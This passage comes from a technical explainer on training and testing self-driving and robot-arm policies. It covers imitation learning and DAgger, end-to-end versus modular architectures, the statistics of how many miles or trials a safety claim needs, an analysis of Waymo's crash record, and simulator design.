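The bound grows with $T$ rather than $T^2$ only if $u$ is small, so its usefulness depends on whether an expert could recover from the policy's error. If a car has drifted 20 centimetres sideways, an expert can correct it within a few seconds. With $u = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the middle term is 1. But if the error sends the car off a bridge, no expert can recover, so $u$ is as large as $T$ and the term is 100 again. DAgger can teach a policy to correct a drift, but irreversible errors have to be rare in the first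 place. DAgger also needs a policy that can reach low error in both unusual and ordinary situations.

The procedure is awkward on a real road because step 2 puts a half-trained policy in control of a car, and step 3 requires a person to say how they would have steered while the policy was driving.

### Training on the policy's own mistakes

The driver-assistance company comma.ai avoided both problems by running the policy in a simulator and using another network as the expert. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulators built from recordings of real driving. One shifts recorded pictures to match the car's new position, and the other is a world model.

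The expert network receives one second of the original recording from several seconds ahead, which gives it information about where the human driver ended up. It plots a path back to that point from wherever the policy has steered the simulated car. The policy receives only the last two seconds and learns to choose the action that follows the expert's path. If it drifts towards the kerb, it learns to steer back.

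Simulated pictures contain small flaws, and a policy can learn to rely on them to steer. Goff and colleagues limit this by adding noise to the picture features, which restricts them to roughly 700 bits of information. They also vary how the simulated car responds to steering, including the effects of delays and wind, so that the policy does not depend on one exact response.

The study compared policies trained in the two simulators with one trained by plain imitation. The closed-loop tests ran in a third simulator, MetaDrive, with the car starting slightly out of position.

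| Test | Plain imitation | Trained with shifted pictures | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to its place in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average error against recorded paths | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy from the world model passed 43 of the 44 driving tests even though it matched the recordings worst, while plain imitation matched them best and drove worst. These small simulated tests have small starting errors, where recovery is easy and $u$ is low, so they do not show how the policies handle a serious mistake. But a difference of 5 to 24 is too large to be luck, and is a good reason to distrust any ranking of policies based only on recordings, including the 5% improvement Yang and colleagues report for Flex.

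Both simulator-trained policies then steered real cars for a group of 500 users over about two months. A driver supervised throughout, and a conventional cruise control handled the speed. The plain-imitation policy was not part of this road comparison. The policy trained in the world model steered for 52% of the distance driven in its 40,026 trips, and the other steered for 48% of the distance in its 47,047 trips. This makes them useful products, but the percentages measure how often drivers were willing to leave the system on, not how safe it was.

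Even with good recovery, a policy that imitates people is still trained to match human driving. Developers therefore often follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as a wide safety margin or a smooth ride. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that this can make a car safer than the human drivers it learned from, especially in rare situations where people react inconsistently. The policy also learns from the results of its own errors, because it trains on its own rollouts. The risk then comes from the simulator and the reward. For example, if the reward for progress is too high, the policy may learn to pass cyclists too closely, and if the simulated cyclists always swerve out of the way, the simulation won't show the collisions this could cause.

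### One network or separate components

Developers disagree about what form information should take as it passes between the parts of a driving system. In the older *modular* design, separate programs send a planner lists of objects and their expected movements, through interfaces that people define and can read. When the system is a single network, its parts pass learned features that people can't read directly.

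Tesla wants no hand-designed interfaces. One reason is that nobody can write down every trade-off, as Elluswamy's puddle example shows. The other is that these interfaces can leave out information the planner needs. An object list may record a pedestrian's position and speed but have no field to show that she is looking at her phone and edging towards the kerb, in which case the planner cannot respond to that behaviour. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that joint training can find the intermediate description that best suits driving, instead of one that suits object detection.

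This is a good argument against making an object list the only link between seeing and steering, but a weaker one for training everything together from the action. Neither π0.7 nor the driving policy of Goff and colleagues uses the errors of its final output to adjust every part. Kadam and Parsa report that attaching an untrained action expert to a model pretrained on images and text can damage what the model has already learned. In π0.7, Ai and colleagues therefore stop the action expert's training signal from reaching the main transformer, which is trained to predict actions as tokens instead. Goff and colleagues call their policy end-to-end, but they trained its image encoder separately, on tasks such as finding lane lines, and froze it while training the rest to steer.

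Waymo's system combines learned features with explicit outputs. A sensor-fusion encoder handles quick reactions, and a second model, trained using Google's Gemini, uses camera data to handle situations that need general knowledge. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the encoder may report free space, while the second model can supply a reason to turn round. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and generates paths for the car. As in Tesla's design, training signals can pass through the whole system, but Waymo's system also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road.

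The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their results, a process called *distillation*. The smaller models have the same structure, so they still produce the explicit outputs, which Waymo uses in three ways. A separate layer in the car uses them to check each path before the car follows it. The simulator can run on compact lists of objects and generate camera images only when needed. Waymo can also use the outputs during training to score the policy's behaviour, because it is easy to compute from a list of objects whether, for example, the car came within half a metre of a cyclist.

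Checking the path against the object list can fail because both may share an error from the encoder. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, she is absent from the list, the path goes through her, and a check that relied on the list alone would approve it. Suppose two thirds of dangerous paths came from objects that the encoder missed. Even a perfect comparison with the object list could then catch at most the remaining third. Catching more would require evidence from outside the shared encoder. This problem limits the simulation and scoring benefits less, because the true positions are known in a simulator.

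Tesla's network can also output objects and a 3D reconstruction, so the companies differ less than their slogans suggest. The main difference is whether separate software in the car uses those outputs to keep it from following a bad path.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, made a mathematical case for separate components in their 2016 paper *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They argued that the choice between training components separately and training end-to-end matters most when a system has to be extremely accurate, and they constructed cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples.

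Suppose the right action depends on five features of a scene, each with ten possible values. If one example of each value is enough, five separate components, one for each feature, can learn from 50 examples. A network that had to see every combination would need 100,000 ($10^5$). Rare failures often involve unusual combinations, such as a traffic light that is out, a police officer waving cars through and a cyclist coming the wrong way, all at the same time.

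The count holds only if the single network cannot reuse what it has learned about one feature when the others change. Results from robot arms suggest that it can, up to a point. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts on a type of robot for which they had collected no folding data, and it succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, also using that robot to fold shirts for the first time, succeeded in 81%. Across all tests, the model's success rate is often above 90% on familiar tasks but only 60 to 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The team also acknowledges that with so much training data it is hard to be sure what is new. Failure rates of 20 to 40% are far too high for driving, so Mobileye's concern remains valid even though its worst case is too pessimistic.

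Separate components have drawbacks that the count leaves out. People have to label objects to train the perception program, whereas a recording of human driving already contains the steering. A planner trained on perfect object lists will receive imperfect ones on the road, which is another distribution shift, this time inside the system. Errors also add up, so each component has to be more reliable than the target for the whole system. If each of five components causes a dangerous failure once in a million decisions, the system may fail five times in a million. More data for the existing components also won't supply an important feature that the designers left out.

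None of the three companies appears to have published a comparison that varies only the architecture. Crash records can't show which architecture works better, and they can't settle the dispute about sensors either. The published experiments cover only parts of the question.

For driving, Yang and colleagues compared Flex with an encoder that arranges its features on three flat grids, giving the network an explicit 3D layout. Flex's error was 0.794, and the best grid version's was 0.974. But the team lists the grid results mainly for reference, because that system used different cameras, trained its language model from scratch and lacked Flex's technique of also training the model to predict paths from incomplete histories. When the team removed this technique from Flex in a shorter training run, the error rose from 0.833 to 0.991. That increase is nearly as large as the gap between the two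 systems, so the 3D layout may have had little to do with the gap.

Evidence from robot arms is cleaner, and it favours some explicit steps. Kadam and Parsa cite the OpenVLA model, whose success rate rose by 28 percentage points when it learned to write out its plan and the positions of objects before acting. This required no extra robot data. For π0.7, a separate network can generate a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. All the relevant robot data showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave, but when Ai and colleagues asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the generated pictures were critical to success.

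Both experiments added an explicit step to a policy that still received the full camera data. This resembles Waymo's arrangement more than a modular system in which the planner receives only a list, and the results count against the view that explicit steps must reduce performance. The support for Waymo is still indirect, because the experiments measured how often robot arms completed household and benchmark tasks, not failures that happen once in a million decisions, where Mobileye expects the designs to differ most.

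## Setting a safety target and working out how much evidence it needs

How reliable a policy has to be depends on what happens when it fails. An 80% success rate is useful in a robot arm that folds shirts but dangerous in a car crossing junctions. Developers therefore need a target before they start testing, and the kind of target determines how much evidence they will need.

### Choosing the target

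For cars, the usual target is to injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the same places. The human figure comes from police records, and the comparison is easy to understand. But the average driver is a fairly low standard, because some drivers are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo uses the average in its published statistics to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are now. In some of its other research, it uses the tougher standard of a sober driver who is watching the danger. No one can calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because their total mileage is unknown.

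People also disagree about how much safer than humans the cars should be. Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, an association of state road-safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) warned that overly strict standards might prevent the widespread use that would show how safe the cars are. Waymo cites a model from RAND, the research institute where Kalra worked, in which releasing cars early, when they were only slightly better than human drivers, prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

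A fleet that is only slightly better than human drivers would still injure many people, and the public may not tolerate that for long. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that a crash involving an Uber test car in 2018 and another with a Cruise robotaxi in 2023 were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes.

Robot arms have no equivalent of the police record, so their developers usually set a maximum failure rate per hour or per task. The choice of unit matters because a slower robot has fewer failures per hour even when each task is equally risky. At one dangerous failure in 10,000 tasks, a robot that does ten tasks an hour has one every 1,000 hours, while a robot that does one task an hour has one every 10,000 hours.

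Developers can also set a separate limit for each hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian on a crossing or closing a gripper on somebody's hand. This takes more work, but a single overall rate can hide a dangerous fault.

A fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still be much more dangerous than human drivers to a particular group of people. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would have about 7 crashes over 10 million miles, compared with about 38 for human drivers at 3.77 per million. If the cars met a road worker holding a stop sign 1,000 times over that distance, and a software fault made them hit the worker in one encounter out of 500, that would add two crashes. The fleet would still have 77% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, down from 82%. But if human drivers hit the worker only once in 50,000 encounters, the cars would be 100 times as likely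 to hit one.

Real data can leave the same doubt. In a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh and colleagues found that, up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers but 19% more crashes involving cyclists. The cyclist figure came from only three crashes, and its 95% interval ran from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate, so the low overall rate gave little assurance about cyclists' safety. Waymo's later data, covering over five times as many miles, shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

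A developer can also find a hazard before it shows up in crash data. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data listed no such crash in Phoenix, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%, because with any higher value a clean run would be even less likely:

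$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

If a robot puts a cup on a shelf 60 times without dropping it, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/60, or 5% (4.9% without the approximation). Its true failure rate may be much lower. A robot that fails 1% of the time would complete all 60 trials without a drop 55% of the time, so 60 trials are enough to rule out a bad robot but too few to identify a very good one. By the same calculation, the comma.ai policies that returned to their lane in 24 out of 24 simulated tests could still fail up to 12% of the time.

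A single failure in the 60 trials raises the limit to 7.7%. To get back to 5%, the engineers would need 93 trials in total, with no further failures. If they fix the fault, they change the policy and need 60 new trials without a failure.

Engineers can easily run trials that aren't independent. If the 60 trials take place in three kitchens, and a certain kind of lighting makes the policy fail every time, they have only three independent trials of that fault. Even if the policy succeeds in all three kitchens, it could still fail in up to 63% of kitchens.

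Because of this bound, strict targets require a lot of testing. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) notes that in real-world tests somebody has to reset the scene by hand for every trial and control where each object starts. At five minutes a trial, 60 trials take five hours, and the 3,000 needed for a limit of 0.1% take 250 hours. A limit of one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours requires 30,000 hours without one, or 3.4 years for a single robot working day and night. To show that a car hits road workers no more than once in 50,000 encounters, a fleet would need 150,000 encounters without hitting one. At the encounter rate in the example above, that would take 1.5 billion miles of driving. This is one reason for using simulators and importance sampling, a method that tests rare situations more often than they occur and corrects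 for the difference afterwards.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this calculation to road deaths. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the number of death-free miles needed to show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet was no worse was

$$n = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \div 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

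Kalra calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, but 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks.

The death rate for 2025 was almost the same, at 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). For the first half of 2026, Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives NHTSA's national estimate as 1.02. The first half usually has the lower rate, so the full-year figure may well be higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* lists the rates that Kalra and Paddock used for less serious outcomes, which require far fewer incident-free miles as evidence.

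| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death, rate used in 2016 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Death, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| Death, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

As human driving gets safer, an automated fleet must drive more miles to show that it is as safe. The table also assumes that the fleet causes no deaths. With one death, it would need 431 million miles at the 2025 human death rate.

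Proving that the cars are better is much harder than proving they are no worse. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. If human drivers would cause $D$ deaths over some distance, the fleet causes $0.8D$ on average, with a typical random variation of $\sqrt{0.8D}$. For the gap of $0.2D$ to stand out with 95% confidence, it has to be at least 1.645 times that variation:

$$0.2D \ge 1.645\sqrt{0.8D} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D \ge 54$$

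At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 54 deaths correspond to 5 billion miles, which the 100-car fleet would take about 225 years to drive. Even then, a fleet that really was 20% safer would pass the test only about half the time.

Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, the RAND version of the paper, that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before their release. Fleets have grown a great deal since. Waymo had covered just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 271 million by the end of June. At that pace, it would take about 16 months to drive another 272 million miles. A large fleet can now cover that distance, but only after release, and few developers leave their software unchanged for 16 months.

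### Why old miles count for less after retraining

These calculations assume a constant failure rate, but retraining can change it. Engineers who retrain a single network to change lanes more smoothly can't be sure that its response to pedestrians won't change, because both depend on many of the same parameters. The new version's actions will also lead it into different situations. The 272 million miles driven without a death therefore put an upper limit only on the old version's death rate.

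To apply evidence from the old version to the new one, engineers need an extra assumption. If they can argue from simulation and regression tests that the new version fails at most $k$ times as often as the old one, the limit for the new version is $3k/n$. With $k = 2$, they need 545 million miles to make the same claim, and the claim depends on the argument for $k$ being sound. Without any such assumption, if ten versions share the original 272 million miles equally, each has 27 million, which is too few to rule out a death rate ten times the human average.

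Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software and hardware versions. The company argues that most of the miles are recent, that dividing them by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that researchers also pool several manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking. These are good reasons to pool the miles when measuring how Waymo's cars have performed so far. The pooled miles don't show that next month's software is safe, and Waymo relies on separate tests and a safety case for that.

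The data for individual years includes too few crashes to show whether the true crash rate changed. Teoh and colleagues counted 16 driverless Waymo crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, and the observed rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. With so few crashes, the true change could be anything from a 62% fall to an 18% rise. The mix of cities also changed, so even a clear fall might not have been due to better software.

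### Comparing two policies

Developers who retrain a policy also want to know whether it has improved. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 40 out of 50 trials (80%) and the new one in 45 out of 50 (90%). With $n$ trials each, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

For $n = 50$ the standard error is 7.1 percentage points. The 95% interval is the observed difference of 10 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from −4 to 24, so the new policy could be slightly worse or much better. With 200 trials of each policy and the same success rates, the standard error is 3.5 points and the interval runs from 3 to 17, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

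If two policies have true success rates of 80% and 90%, an experiment with 50 trials of each will detect the difference only about 29% of the time. In about one such experiment out of ten, the worse policy will do at least as well as the better one. With 200 trials of each, the chance of detecting the difference rises to about 80%. Rare failures require far more trials. To have the same 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, an experiment needs about 23,500 trials per policy.

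Starting both policies from the same positions helps because it removes differences in scene difficulty. In the best case, the old policy fails at ten starts and the new one fails at only five of those, so they disagree on five starts, always in favour of the new one. If the policies were equally good, five disagreements would all go the same way one time in 16, or about 6%, so even this result is not quite conclusive. In real trials, the person resetting the objects should also follow a random order and, if possible, not know which policy is running.

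Choosing the best of many versions creates another error. Suppose engineers save ten versions during training, each with a true success rate of 80%, and give each one 50 trials. The best score will average about 89%. The engineers can avoid this error by testing the winner again on new trials and reporting only that result. Wang and colleagues recommend simulators for choosing among versions, provided that the simulated results match the real ones, because simulators reset quickly and make starting positions easy to repeat.

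### Waymo's crash record

This table compares Waymo's crash counts through June 2026 with the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles in the same areas. The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals use the standard method for small counts and treat the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
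|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

Chance can't explain differences this large. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169. The smaller reduction in rear-end crashes is probably due in large part to other drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the 40% reduction could be due to chance.

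To calculate the expected numbers, Waymo divides the vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a collision between two human drivers involves two cars, and both cars' miles are in the total. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crash rate with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet of average safety look nearly twice as dangerous as it was.

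Waymo's staff have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, along with results at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. Waymo also worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a study of 25 million miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so little of the difference is due to Waymo's cars being newer.

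### How far the comparison holds

Human and driverless crash records differ because Waymo has had to report very minor contacts, while people often don't report even crashes that cause injury. In the data that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes over 50 million miles. Counting all of them would make the cars' crash rate 83% higher than the human rate of police-reported crashes.

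The researchers therefore read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept 64 of the 372, including every "maybe", which produced the 68% reduction (95% interval 60–75%). This judgement is subjective, but its effect on the result can be tested. Across all the companies in the study, 16% of the crashes they judged too minor to report had police involvement on record. Adding back 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes brings its total to about 113, and its rate is still 44% below the human rate.

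Waymo handles the reporting gap differently, by assuming that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raising the expected number to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to the figure for serious injuries. However, it may have missed some of its own serious crashes, because it counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it. If the true number of these crashes were nine instead of three, the reduction would still be 84%.

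The federal reporting rules changed in June 2025, when a higher damage threshold removed many minor incidents from the reports, a change Waymo (2025) mentions in its data notes. A fall in total reported crashes after that date may therefore reflect the new threshold rather than safer driving. Companies still have to report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers on similar roads is a more serious difficulty. In San Francisco, Waymo calculates that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while its cars have 0.67, or 90% fewer. Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of only 1.28 for the wider San Francisco area. Even if that figure is corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's rate would be only 64% lower. The wider area includes Oakland and quieter suburbs, so its rate is too low a benchmark for cars that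 mostly drive in the dense city. But the gap shows that the benchmark affects the result more than Waymo's performance does. Waymo's injury crash rate varies between cities only from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71.

Some differences remain even with good local matching. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without data on miles driven at each speed limit, it's impossible to tell how much this helps Waymo. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day either. This may make its cars look worse than they are, because human crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. None of the comparisons cover freeways or heavy snow.

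Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures look better, since nobody inside can be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. This is good support for the overall result, but it doesn't remove the bias from the injury figures.

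Waymo wrote most of the research, but that matters less because anyone can download the crash list and the IIHS study used its own method. The two groups aren't completely separate, since Teoh and Kidd of the IIHS study had earlier written a checklist for such studies with several Waymo researchers. The IIHS study was also still a preprint when IIHS published it in July 2026. Both groups rely on Waymo's mileage figures, but Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than fivefold to erase the difference in injury crashes, which is hard to believe. Independent mileage checks would be more valuable for companies with a smaller difference in crashes, and Teoh and colleagues want the federal government to require mileage reports from all companies.

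Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether they are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The human figures in the IIHS study imply about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city streets, so average drivers would have been in about six such crashes over Waymo's total distance. A fleet that was 20% safer would have been in about five, which is statistically indistinguishable from six. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles, and it includes deaths in its serious-injury category. At least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist rear-ended one and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off, according to the *Data* article.

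Waymo also cites its simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, as evidence. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are only as reliable as the simulator, and in the first case the software mainly had to avoid repeating the human driver's mistake.

IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The result applies only to Waymo's cars in the places studied, so other companies need their own evidence. Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 unsupervised miles shows little, because by Waymo's benchmark for Austin, average human drivers would have had only 0.06 serious-injury crashes over that distance, and about one crash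 with any injury. Even Tesla's October total of 3.1 million miles, without a serious-injury crash, could rule out only rates above about six times the human rate.

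## Building the simulator

A developer who needs 150,000 encounters with road workers can't wait for a fleet of vehicles to have that many, and nobody would stage the dangerous ones on a real road. A simulator can produce as many as the developer wants, but they count as evidence only if each action has similar results in the simulator and in reality.

### One step of a simulation

A closed-loop simulator stores a *state*, which includes the car's position, speed and heading, the positions of other road users, the traffic lights and the weather. At each step:

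1. The simulator computes what the sensors would report in that state.
2. The policy takes these readings and returns an action.
3. A vehicle model computes how the action moves the car.
4. A traffic model moves everyone else, ideally in response to what the car has just done.

The new state is the start of the next step. For the vehicle model, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroNCAP*, use the common "bicycle" model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. For position $(x, y)$, heading $\theta$, speed $v$, acceleration $a$, front-wheel angle $\delta$ and distance $L$ between the axles, it is

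$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v\cos\theta, \quad \frac{dy}{dt} = v\sin\theta, \quad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L}, \quad \frac{dv}{dt} = a$$

If a car with axles 2.7 metres apart is travelling at 15 metres a second, turning its front wheels by one degree makes it turn at 5.6 degrees a second. After one second it is 73 centimetres to the side of its original line. The model leaves out delays, friction and suspension. A real car whose steering takes 0.2 seconds to respond travels 3 metres before it starts to turn, and on ice it may hardly turn at all.

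The traffic model is harder to get right. If the policy edges the car into a gap, the driver behind may brake, swerve or speed up, and no equation predicts which. Developers use recorded paths, hand-written rules or a network trained on human driving to model other drivers.

### Replaying recordings

The simulator that needs the least computation replays everything except the policy's own car from a recording. Other road users follow their recorded paths, and the software checks whether the car hits any of them. Simulators such as Waymax represent the scene as a list of objects and don't render images, so they can run huge numbers of rollouts in parallel, but they can't test a policy that needs camera images. Engineers can feed such a policy the recorded images, but these are correct only while the car stays on the recorded path.

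Replay also goes wrong because the recorded drivers don't react. Suppose the human driver in the recording held 15 metres a second with another car 20 metres behind. If the policy slows to 12, the other car keeps to its recorded speed and hits it 6.7 seconds later, where a real driver would have eased off. The opposite error is more dangerous. If a recorded driver braked to let the human merge, that car will also brake for a policy that merges far too late for a real driver to notice.

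Replay is therefore best for testing whether the software recognises what is in a scene, and for testing its decisions over the first second or two, before the policy's path moves far from the recorded one.

### Hand-built physics engines

In simulators such as CARLA and MetaDrive, artists model the streets and vehicles, programmers write the traffic rules, and a physics engine computes the motion. Robot arms need a more detailed engine because their work depends on contact. At each step, often a few milliseconds or less, the engine adds up the forces on every object, updates the speeds and positions, and pushes apart any objects that overlap. Friction then determines whether a grip holds. Two fingers that each press with force $N$ can hold up a cup of mass $m$ if

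$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. For a 300-gram cup and $\mu = 0.5$, each finger has to press with 2.9 newtons. If the real cup is wet and $\mu$ is 0.3, it takes 4.9 newtons, and a policy that learned to press with 3.5 in the simulator will drop it.

Most of the work in using these engines goes into building the world. Once it is built, the software knows the exact position of every object, engineers can repeat a run exactly, and crashes do no damage, which makes the engines well suited to reinforcement learning. Ljungbergh and colleagues point out that it is hard to make the images look real and to create enough different objects to match the variety of a real street. A policy that does well in a simulated town with 30 models of car may fail when it meets something the simulator lacked, such as a tractor towing a boat.

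*Domain randomisation* is a way to train a policy in a simulator that is known to be inaccurate. Engineers draw new settings for every rollout, such as the friction, the weights, the lighting, the colours, the camera's position and the delay in the motors. They then train the policy $\pi$ for the best average result:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[R(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is one set of settings, $p(\xi)$ is the range from which engineers draw it, and $R$ is the score of the rollout. If the real world falls within that range, it is one more variation for the policy. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. The varied steering response in comma.ai's training is another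 example of the method.

Choosing the range involves a trade-off. If the friction coefficient varies from 0.2 to 0.8, a policy that can't detect slipping has to press with 7.4 newtons to hold the cup in every variation, which may crush a paper one. A policy with touch sensors, or with a memory of the last few moments, can estimate the friction and adjust its grip. But if the range is too narrow, the real value may fall outside it. If engineers vary ten independent settings and each range has a 95% chance of including the real value, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. Randomisation also can't make up for something the simulator lacks. For example, no setting will make a towel fold if the engine treats it as a rigid sheet.

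### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

*Neural rendering* avoids most of the artists' work by building the scene from a recorded drive. In a *neural radiance field*, or NeRF, a network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density, from which the renderer computes how opaque each short stretch of air or surface is. To compute a pixel, the renderer follows a ray out from the camera, samples points along it and adds up their colours $c_i$, weighted by their opacities $\alpha_i$ and dimmed by whatever is in front:

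$$C = \sum_i \alpha_i c_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

If the ray passes through mist with an opacity of 0.2 and then hits a lorry, the pixel is 20% mist and 80% lorry. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the recorded ones. Engineers can then move the camera to places the recording car never went, remove vehicles, or give them new paths.

Ljungbergh and colleagues used this to stage near-crashes that nobody could safely record. They started from 14 drives in nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, removed the moving traffic and put one vehicle back, either stopped in the car's lane, coming towards the car in that lane, or crossing from the side. If the car held its speed and steering, it would hit the vehicle after about four seconds. The team ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes.

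They tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end planners from 2023 that also output a list of the objects around the car. An optional extra step adjusts the planned path to avoid obstacles the network predicts. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that keeps the car's speed constant and brakes only if the planner's own object list shows something in a 4-metre-wide corridor ahead, within two seconds' travel.

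| Collisions, % of runs | Stopped vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network only | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
| UniAD, path adjusted | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| VAD, network only | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| VAD, path adjusted | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's object list | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Braking rule, VAD's object list | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |

Both networks drove into a stopped vehicle about nine times in ten, although they detected it at least 97% of the time when it was 5 to 15 metres away. A braking rule that used the same detections avoided the vehicle in more than 90% of runs, so poor rendering can't explain most of the crashes. The networks had learned from ordinary driving, in which nobody needs to swerve, and the paths they planned did not take their detections into account.

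Adjusting the path helped most with stopped vehicles. But the method moves each point of the path separately, and in some runs this steered the car into the other vehicle and made the car accelerate just before impact. Under the braking rule, the car crashed in every run with an oncoming vehicle, because braking can't prevent a head-on collision if the other vehicle keeps coming. Braking still cut the impact speed by nearly half.

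These planners are three years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current policies. The simulator could render only rigid objects, so there were no pedestrians, and it could not render rain accurately. Its images had flaws when the car moved far from the recorded path or very close to another vehicle. The inserted vehicle never reacted. Every scene needs its own recording and training run, which took 100,000 steps in this study. Reconstruction works best for "what if" questions that stay close to a real drive, such as whether the car would have stopped if the van had been parked ten metres nearer.

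### World models

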